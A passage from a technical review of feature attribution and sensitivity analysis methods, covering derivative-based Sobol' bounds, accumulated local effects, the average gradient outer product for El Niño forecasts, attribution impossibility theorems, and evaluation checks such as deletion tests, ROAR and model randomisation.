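For x₁·x₂ with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, V is 7/144. Each input has a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. The total indices add up to 8/7 because each includes the interaction's share of 1/7.

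Estimating these indices can take a great many runs of the model. The mean squared slope gives an upper limit instead. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1,

Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ ≤ νᵢ / (π²·V).

This follows from the Poincaré inequality. With all the other inputs fixed, let u(xᵢ) be the output minus its average over xᵢ. The inequality bounds the average of u² by the average squared slope divided by π². Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into V·Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ and the right side into νᵢ/π². So the output can't vary much along xᵢ if its average squared slope in that direction is small. The two sides are equal for half a cosine wave, cos(πx), so no constant smaller than 1/π² would work for every function.

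For a variable uniform between a and b, the constant 1/π² becomes (b − a)²/π², and for a normal variable it becomes the variable's variance. This factor does real work, because a slope alone doesn't account for how far the variable moves. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the inequality to many other continuous distributions and tested it on a standard function of 20 inputs. Four of the inputs show what the bound can do:

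| Input | Mean squared slope | Constant | Upper bound | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 2,857 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X3 | 31,653 | 0.25 | 7.98 | 0.165 |
| X9 | 2,250 | 0.101 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
| X14 | 43 | 0.333 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

X2 has a larger mean squared slope than X9, but its total index is less than a sixth of X9's because X2 varies over a much narrower range. The constant in the bound corrects for this difference in range, but the bound still ranks X3 too high. X3 has the largest bound and by far the largest mean squared slope, yet it ranks only third by total index. Its bound of 7.98 is also uninformative, since an index can't exceed 1.

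The bound for X14 shows that this input accounts for at most 1.4% of the variance, so an analyst can fix it at a typical value and drop it from further study. Kucherenko and Iooss recommend DGSM for such screening but warn that, for highly nonlinear models, its ranking of the important variables can differ greatly from the Sobol' ranking. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) adds that the quality of the screening depends on how tight the constant in the bound is. The bound must also be estimated from enough samples. In one four-input test, Kucherenko and Iooss found that estimates from fewer than about 30 points could fall below the index they were meant to bound.

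With finite differences, both measures take roughly one model run per input at every sampled point, plus one. For a neural network, a backward pass gives all the slopes at a point for at most four to six runs' worth of computation, regardless of the number of inputs.

### Steep slopes with little effect

Mean squared slopes fail most clearly when a variable moves the output up and down rapidly by small amounts. Consider

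f = x₁ + 0.1·sin(20πx₂),

with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute slope | 1 | 4 |
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 19.7 |
| Variance contributed | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Upper bound on that index | 1.15 | 22.6 |

The second variable has about 20 times the mean squared slope of the first but about one seventeenth of its variance. The ripple that disturbed single gradients earlier did so for the same reason. A wave of height A and frequency ω contributes A²/2 to the variance but A²ω²/2 to the mean squared slope. Taking more samples doesn't remove the mismatch, because the slopes really are that steep.

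Kucherenko and Iooss also describe a bound that gives less weight to slopes near the ends of the range. It equals the true index for x₁ but is still 18.6 for x₂. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) continues work on such bounds, but any bound of this type has to cover the case where a steep slope continues far enough to matter.

The Morris method has the opposite weakness. It can miss effects narrower than its steps, which are a sizeable fraction of the range. On a grid with 11 levels, each step is a multiple of 0.1 and spans a whole number of waves, so every difference for x₂ is exactly zero. The method happens to rank the variables correctly here, but it would also give zero for x₂ if the wave were ten times as high.

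A large mean squared slope should therefore be only the starting point for measuring how much of the output's variation a variable accounts for. You can then compute Sobol' indices for the few variables that pass the screening, or add up the slopes along the variable's range so that rises and falls offset each other where they occur.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) take that second approach and return a curve instead of a number. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method, and he and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version in 2020. The curve for variable j is

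ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz − constant,

where z runs from the bottom of the variable's range to x. At each value z, the method averages the slope over the rows of data in which xⱼ is close to z. It then integrates those averages and shifts the curve so that its mean over the data is zero. Integrated gradients also adds up slopes, but along one path to one input, whereas ALE uses different rows at each point of the range.

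In practice, the calculation doesn't need derivatives, so it also works for decision trees:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into intervals that contain about equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, compute the output with xⱼ set to the top of the row's interval and again with xⱼ set to the bottom, leaving the other inputs unchanged.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and subtract the mean.

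This takes two model runs per row, regardless of the number of intervals. The more familiar partial dependence plot sets xⱼ to each value in turn for every row and averages the outputs, so with 50 values it takes 50 runs per row.

ALE works for both of the awkward functions above. For (x − 0.5)², it recovers the parabola up to a vertical shift. For x₁ + 0.1·sin(20πx₂), the curve for x₁ rises by 1 and the curve for x₂ oscillates within a band of width 0.2, so x₁ is clearly the more important variable. The intervals have to be narrow enough to capture the oscillation. With ten equal intervals, each would contain one full period of the sine, and the curve for x₂ would be flat.

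#### Correlated variables

Apley designed accumulated local effects (ALE) for correlated variables. In his main example, x₁ and x₂ lie close to the line x₁ = x₂, with a little independent noise in each, and the true output is x₁ + x₂². A partial dependence plot for x₁ pairs low values of x₁ with high values of x₂, a combination absent from the training data. ALE changes x₁ only within a narrow interval, so each altered row stays close to real data.

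He fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves to 200 such points. The partial dependence plots were very inaccurate, while ALE came close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. He then added noise to the output and fitted small neural networks to 50 fresh datasets. ALE was close to the truth every time, but partial dependence was too inaccurate to be very useful on many of them. The networks all predicted well, with a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, so high predictive accuracy did not mean that the partial dependence plots were right.

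Averaging slopes instead of outputs also matters. If you average the output over the rows where x₁ is near 0.3, you mix in the effect of x₂, which is near 0.3 in those rows too. ALE subtracts the output at one end of an interval from the output at the other, so the x₂² term, which is the same in both, cancels.

#### Interacting variables

The subtraction works cleanly only when the variables have separate effects. For x₁·x₂, with both inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, the average of x₂ at x₁ = z is ρz. Integrating this gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2 as the ALE curve for x₁. (Apley prints twice this value.) The output is a straight-line function of x₁ in every row, and x₁ matters in nearly all of them, but the ALE curve is flat when ρ = 0 and a parabola when ρ = 0.8.

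The parabola shows that raising x₁ tends to raise the output where x₁ is already high, because x₂ tends to be high there too. It doesn't show what would happen to one person whose x₁ went from 0 to 2. If that person's x₂ is zero, the output wouldn't change, even though the curve rises by 1.6. Apley's remedy is a second-order ALE surface for each pair of variables, and he advises against reading the single-variable curves on their own when interactions are strong.

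Each of the measures in this section loses something in these two situations:

| Measure | When variables interact | When variables are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | Positive and negative effects can cancel | Describes changes in one variable alone, which may rarely occur |
| Mean squared slope | Includes interactions but can't separate them from curvature | Loses its proven link to Sobol' indices |
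| Histogram of slopes | Shows the spread but not its cause | Can include slopes in directions the data never take |
| Sobol' indices | Total indices count a shared effect more than once | The variance no longer splits into separate shares |
| ALE curve | Can be flat, or bend where no row's own curve does | Works while each variable still varies independently of the others |

### The average gradient outer product and El Niño

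Averages over a whole dataset can also help to explain one prediction. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, use the matrix

M = (1/n)·Σₖ ∇f(zₖ)·∇f(zₖ)ᵀ,

where z₁, …, zₙ are the training inputs. The diagonal of this matrix holds the mean squared slopes. Each entry off the diagonal is the average product of two inputs' slopes, which is positive if the slopes usually have the same sign. M therefore records which combinations of inputs the model responds to, as well as which single inputs.

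The explanation of an input x is the vector M^½·(x − μ), scaled to length 1, where μ is the mean input and M^½ is the square root of the matrix M. If M is diagonal, each variable's score before scaling is its departure from the mean multiplied by its root-mean-square slope. Integrated gradients would instead use the average slope along the path from μ to x.

The data came from 12,000 simulated years of the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific. Hui and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer to predict sea-surface temperature in the eastern Pacific ten months ahead. Each input consisted of 2,162 numbers describing ocean temperature, currents and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and the cold water below. All three networks explained more than 95% of the variance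 on held-out test years.

They compared explanations of the most extreme El Niño in the test years using four scores, each with a best value of 1. Sensitivity measures how steeply the output changes in the direction of the explanation. Attribution keeps only the part of the input's departure from the mean that lies along the explanation, and checks how well this reproduces the change in the prediction. Robustness compares explanations of similar inputs, and coherence measures smoothness across the map. The convolutional network's scores were:

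| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient outer product | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Expected gradients (GradientSHAP) | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The new method ranked first on the last three scores for all three networks, though the plain gradient came close on attribution for the fully connected network (0.87 against 0.90). On the vision transformer, the new method had the lowest sensitivity of the four.

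Some of this advantage comes from how the explanations are scored. The attribution score treats every explanation as a direction in which to move the input, but integrated gradients doesn't produce directions. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients correctly gives each input a contribution of 1. Moving the input along (1, 1) doesn't change the output, so integrated gradients scores zero. Dividing each contribution by that input's change from the baseline gives the average slopes, (1, −1), which would score perfectly, but the comparison doesn't include them.

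The high robustness is also partly due to the method itself. M is the same for every input, so similar inputs get similar explanations no matter how erratic the network is around them. The explanation of a new event never uses the gradient at that event. The explanation also can't show the direction of the effect, because a model and its negative have the same M.

The physical tests are more persuasive. Hui and colleagues nudged the Zebiak–Cane model itself over three simulated months until its state matched the explanation as strongly as the extreme event had, then let it run freely for ten more months. They started from ten ordinary states. Nine runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C above the reference climate, close to the original event's 4.45°C, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. Nudging the model toward La Niña in the same way produced cooling of 1.46°C to 1.86°C in the nine runs that could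 be completed, compared with 2.14°C in the original event.

On average, nudging towards the new method's pattern produced more warming than any other pattern tested. For cooling, the plain gradient and a simple average of the strongest past events did about as well as the new method. The nudges could also change anything that usually varies with the pattern in the simulation, so the runs don't isolate the pattern's own effect. Pushing the original events further along the pattern hardly strengthened them, which Hui and colleagues read as a sign of saturation or of a nonlinear return towards normal.

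For El Niño, the pattern combined a deep thermocline along the equator with a shallow one in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial part fits the established theory that warm water builds up there before an event. The southeastern part may be peculiar to the Zebiak–Cane model. Ocean currents made up 54.5% of the explanation's squared size, but their pattern had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the currents that preceded strong events. The network responds strongly to patterns of currents that aren't typical of the events it predicts.

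### Slopes in directions the data never take

Two models can give the same output for every input in the data and still have different slopes, as the pair with x₂ = x₁² did earlier. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) examines whether averaging over a dataset removes this difference. It uses forecasting models that have known formulas and take the last two values of a series, x₁ and x₂, as inputs.

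In the key case, the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δx₁. The paper compares

- f = βx₂
- g = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The bracket in g is zero for every input in the data, so the two models make the same forecasts there. But the slope of g with respect to x₁ is −γδ at every point, so averaging can't remove it. The paper's average scores for x₁ in g were 0.25 for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and 0.20 for integrated gradients and a version adapted to time series. All four methods gave x₁ a score of zero in f. ALE would fail as well, since its curve for x₁ in g would be a straight line with slope −γδ.

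This shows that the problem can occur, but the models were built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. The paper's standard for a correct answer is also questionable. It requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. That condition applies to x₁, but also to x₂, which x₁ determines exactly. Applied consistently, the standard would give both inputs a score of zero, although the forecast varies with both. The paper also states that a nonzero average absolute gradient is enough to establish a direct link between an input and the forecast, which its own example contradicts.

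Three other methods in the study, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, replace an input with values that are plausible given the rest of the series. They correctly gave x₁ zero credit in g. However, when a model used x₁ directly, FIT and WinIT still gave it zero and Dynamask gave it 0.01, so they avoided false credit mainly by giving x₁ hardly any credit in either case.

When inputs are this closely tied, it makes more sense to measure them together. If x₁ rises by 1, x₂ must rise by δ in the data. The combined slope for that joint step is βδ for f and −γδ + (β + γ)δ = βδ for g. The two models agree because the joint step is a change that can happen in the data, while the way each model splits the slope between x₁ and x₂ depends on inputs that never occur.

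## Checking an attribution before relying on it

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead someone asking a different question. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both outputs go from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0 gives x a contribution of 1 in each. But g peaks at x = 0.75 and is falling when x reaches 1.

| At x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
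| IG with a baseline of 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output if x drops to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| Change in output if x rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.12 |

A test of an attribution should make the same kind of change that the question is about. Setting x to 0 confirms the IG scores and raising x a little confirms the slopes, but neither test checks the other quantity. If the output is a loan applicant's chance of approval, the applicant needs the last two rows, and would be misled about g by relying on an attribution that passed the first test.

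### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this example. The result concerns someone who sees only a feature's attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves within a distance δ of the feature's current value. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features.

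For completeness, the theorem uses the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a whole dataset. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. The main theorem also needs two assumptions:

- Part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the feature's current value. A black image usually meets this condition, as does a dataset with a single example outside that interval.
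- The class of possible models includes every function that follows the behaviour in question within δ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions when the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

A model that depends on one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. By completeness, that feature's attribution equals the output at x minus the output at the baseline. You can therefore change the attribution by changing the baseline output, while leaving the curve near x as it is. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the output is 2 − x from x = 0.9 upwards. Below that, the output follows a straight line from −4 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9. At x = 1 the slope is −1, but the attribution is 5. If the line starts from 1 instead of −4, the slope at x = 1 is still −1, but the attribution is zero.

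Any attribution is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to choose between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p and q be its worst-case chances of recognising the first and the second, respectively. Guessing with a coin gives p + q = 1, and by the theorem, no rule can achieve a larger sum.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from attribution scores. This limit is worst-case, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for a typical trained model. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties at once, but IG satisfies both properties the theorem names.

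Bilodeau and colleagues do give a result about averages. They state that for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. This holds if the baseline values average zero, but the proposition as printed requires only that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. A single baseline of 0.8 with n = 2 meets that condition, yet the signs then differ only about 2% of the time.

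### When the gradient does better

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably tell features that barely affect the output nearby from features that affect it more, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. This claim also needs a qualification, because the proposition uses one neighbourhood size for a whole class of differentiable models. The function c(x − 1)² has a slope of zero at x = 1 for every c, but a large enough c makes it change by any chosen amount within a neighbourhood of fixed size. The claim holds if the models' curvature is limited or if the neighbourhood can shrink to suit each model.

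Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar condition through a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity means roughly how well the set can fit random labels. A gradient at one point is not informative about differentiable models in general, but it becomes informative if the developer also guarantees that the model's slopes and curvatures are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

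They cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act as establishing a right to an explanation, and conclude that current explanations of single points would hardly be appropriate under it. This is a serious objection for a rejected applicant who has only the explanation, but an engineer who can run the model is in a much better position to check it.

### What the experiments measured

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, using five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and abalone age, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To get the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output at 20 values.

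One task was to determine whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and the other was to determine whether the output varied more with that feature than with 80% of the others. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

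The first task put IG at a disadvantage because its scoring rule treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. IG scores don't reliably indicate this, even for a straight line. For f(x) = x and a baseline of 0, the input x = −1 gets a score of −1, although raising x raises the output. The tabular data were centred on zero, so a zero baseline caused this reversal for every feature below its mean. With each feature's minimum as the baseline, no reversal can occur, and IG generally did better.

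The experiment used raw IG scores. Dividing each score by the feature's change from the baseline would recover the average slope and remove the reversal. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a way of reading attributions that some published work relies on, but weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the changes it involves. For g, evaluating the output at 0.99 and 1.01 is enough to show that it falls as x rises. To find out whether a model ignores a feature nearby, you can sample n values within δ of the current one and see whether the output ever changes. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input, they give the chance of catching an effect of size ε as

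1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and the paper's estimate for ten features is roughly 20,000. Testing the ten features separately would take about 50 runs but would miss joint effects, such as a ceiling that two inputs share. The guarantee also depends on L, which few developers know for a trained network.

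*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributing outputs to groups of features, makes two unfair criticisms of Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result. It calls the result unsurprising because a linear model can't capture a highly nonlinear one, but the counterexamples need only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues give no clear suggestions about what to do next, but their paper devotes a section to querying the model. *Sum-of-Parts* is more persuasive when it shows that scoring features one by one can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

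*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero. It also shows that SHAP scores can be misleading in a regression model even though there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

### A chaotic system with known derivatives

Most tests of attributions have no correct answer to compare with. Higgs and colleagues found a case that does, by training a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaos:

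dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state (x, y, z) traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Nearby states tend to stay close for a while on a lobe, but between the lobes a tiny difference can determine which one the state enters next. The network takes the current state and predicts the state 0.25 time units later. It has three hidden layers and explains 99.99% of the variance on held-out data.

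The equations determine exactly how the later state responds to a small change in the earlier one. Higgs and colleagues replaced the network's gradients with these true derivatives in each method's formula to get a reference for each family of methods.

| Methods | Matching reference |
|---|---|
| Gradient | True derivatives at the current state |
| Gradient × input and three rules for relevance propagation | True derivatives multiplied by the current values |
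| IG and exact Shapley values | True derivatives averaged along the path from the mean state, multiplied by the change from that state |

The network's sensitivity was weak on the two lobes and peaked between them, where y mattered most, then x, and z mattered little. Gradient × input attributions for x and y were small in the same region because both inputs are close to zero there. IG attributions, with the mean state as the baseline, were small for all three inputs near the centre. These maps are compatible because a small change to a state can have a large effect on the output even when the state is close to the baseline.

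They then compared the methods with the references at 500 states, using all nine pairs of input and output.

| Measure of agreement | Matching reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |

The range of 0.86 to 0.99 leaves out one propagation rule, which passes back only positive contributions and agreed less well with the rest of its family. Signs separate the families less clearly than magnitudes do, and random signs would agree half the time.

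Some of this grouping is built in, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it matches. The comparison can't show which family is best, but it does show that an accurate method can score very poorly against the wrong reference. A low score against the right reference is also ambiguous, because if the network learned the wrong slopes, a gradient that accurately reflects them won't match the physics.

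#### Good forecasts with unrealistic slopes

For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference improved as the true derivatives became more lopsided, meaning that the system stretched differences much more in one direction than in another. The rank correlation between lopsidedness and disagreement ranged from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors, by contrast, grew slightly with lopsidedness (correlation 0.23). Agreement was therefore often poorest on the stable lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate.

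Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. Between the lobes, it has to learn the dominant direction of growth. This explanation is plausible, but the measure of agreement may also be part of the reason. The measure compares the direction of the two sets of scores, so when one direction of stretching dominates, a network that gets that direction right shows high agreement even if its other slopes are poor. Either way, an accurate forecast is not evidence that the network's attributions are physically realistic.

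Few real systems have equations this simple, but some have approximate references. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues that compared the derivatives of two machine-learning weather models with those of a conventional one. GraphCast, one of the machine-learning models, overestimated the sensitivity to moisture by a factor of about ten.

### How deletion tests mislead

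Without a reference, most researchers fall back on deletion tests. These can mislead in several ways, even when the attributions they test are correct.

Removing features often creates inputs unlike any in the data. The earlier models x₁ and x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₁²) agree whenever x₂ = x₁². At (1, 1), setting x₂ to 0 leaves the first output at 1 but changes the second from 1 to −4. If x₂ = x₁² in all real data, this large difference occurs at an input the models will never receive. Higgs and colleagues point out that changing one weather variable at a time can break the physical balance between variables, and they suggest changing coherent groups together.

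When features are redundant, which ranking scores better in a removal test can depend on how many features the tester removes. Take min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing x₁ alone changes nothing, while removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 0.1, so a ranking that puts x₃ first scores better when the tester removes one feature. But removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, while removing x₃ and x₁ lowers it by only 0.1, so a ranking that puts x₁ and x₂ first scores better when the tester removes two.

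The fill-in value acts as a baseline. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0.2), replacing each input with 0 lowers the output by 1 and 0.2, so x₁ matters more. Replacing each with 0.9, which might be the mean, lowers the output by 0.1 for x₁ and raises it by 0.7 for x₂. This is why the black fill-in favoured IG in the 2016 deletion test. Insertion tests have the same problem, because the starting image serves as the baseline.

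A deletion test also can't show that a feature is related to the thing being predicted. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, one that improves predictions without being predictive itself. Gradients, IG, SHAP and deletion tests can all assign it importance.

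In their simplest case, x₁ equals the target minus x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to the target, and the model computes x₁ + x₂. Changing only the input value for x₂ changes the output by the same amount. If x₂ changed in the real world, x₁ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. Crediting x₂ is therefore right for an engineer who wants to know what the model computes, but wrong for a doctor looking for causes of the disease. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question formally before they design or test a method, which would at least make clear which of these purposes an attribution serves.

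### Retraining after removal

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around the problem of unnatural inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by attribution.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of them with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
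4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal.

The new network was trained on altered images, so such images no longer fall outside the range of its training data. A fall in accuracy then suggests that the removed pixels carried information. On artificial data, accuracy held steady until the removals reached the informative features, at the 75% mark.

Redundancy remains a problem, as the paper acknowledges, because when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The test also measures how much information the remaining pixels hold for a new network, while most users want to know which features the original network used. The new network may learn to use features that the original ignored. It can even use the pattern of removed pixels, since removing exactly the object's pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the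 object.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which took 120 training runs, too many to run on ImageNet. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, IG did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are biased towards blurry attribution maps. This is probably because removing the pixels a blurry map highlights takes out whole patches, whereas scattered removals leave neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones. IG's maps tend to be grainy, so its poor score may partly reflect this bias.

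### Randomising the model or the labels

Also in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that don't require removing anything. One replaces the network's weights with random values, one layer at a time or cumulatively. The other trains a network on shuffled labels. In both cases, the attribution map should change substantially, because a map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned.

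Guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through, failed both checks. Sarpong and Commey list the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and IG as passing both, but stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. For instance, IG passes both checks but doesn't distinguish f from g in the example at the start of this section.

Judging IG and gradient × input maps by eye is risky. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so part of the image stays visible in the map even when the network is fully randomised. It is safer to compare the maps from the trained and randomised networks numerically, after dividing each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline where that distance isn't zero.

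These checks are now a routine part of evaluations. Hui and colleagues describe a 2024 assessment in which Bommer and colleagues judged methods for climate science on five properties, including randomisation. In a more demanding test, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Bastings and colleagues, the tester plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label. The tester confirms that the trained model uses the shortcut, then checks whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. This lets the tester compare the attribution with a correct answer for a real network, but only for the kind of shortcut planted.

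Another useful check is to retrain the model on the same data with a different random seed and compare the attributions. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed in their seeds, though all of them classified well. The study relates this to the axiom of implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and two networks can be similarly accurate without doing so. Each map may be right about its own network, but maps that vary this much with the seed are a poor basis for claims about the heart.

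Correlated inputs make such reversals more likely. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example in which about half of 20 retrained credit models rank income as the top feature and the rest rank debt-to-income ratio first. It proves that, when features are collinear, no ranking based on a single model can at once be faithful to that model, stable across retraining and complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features. This theorem is separate from those of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concern one trained model at a time.

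### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. It covers:

- the question: the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature and how the map was processed for display, and the baseline;
- the method: how it represents a missing feature, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the size of the numerical error;
- the evidence: a randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

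Their worked example uses IG to explain the logit of a ResNet-50 image classifier, with a heavily blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps. The integration error is below 1% when checked against 2,000 steps, and the insertion score is 0.74. The example is admirably short, but to judge it, a reader would also need to know the insertion score for a random ranking and whether the map shows signed or absolute values. The checklist itself requires the latter.

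For a gradient-based attribution, the essential items fit in a small table. Here they are for the running example, 1 − exp(−5x), at x = 1:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The function's value, with no further transformation |
| Baseline | x = 0 |
| Path | Straight line |
| Steps | 10, with the slope sampled in the middle of each step |
| Attribution | 0.983 |
| Completeness gap | 0.010, or 1% of the true rise of 0.993 |
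| Input distribution | Not used for this attribution; uniform from 0 to 1 for any claim about the whole range |
| Second defensible choice | With a baseline of 0.5, the exact attribution is 0.075 |

The completeness gap checks only whether the attributions sum to the change in the model's output. For estimates of how a language model's parts affect its output, the reliability score for attribution patching is a better warning sign, and the top-ranked parts are worth patching directly.

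The last row goes beyond the checklist, which calls for authors to state their choices but not to vary them. The second choice should be one a critic could reasonably have made, such as the data mean instead of zero, or the logit instead of the probability. If the main features keep their rank and sign, the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. Otherwise, both results may still be correct, as they were for the temperature network, and the report should state which comparison each result is based on.
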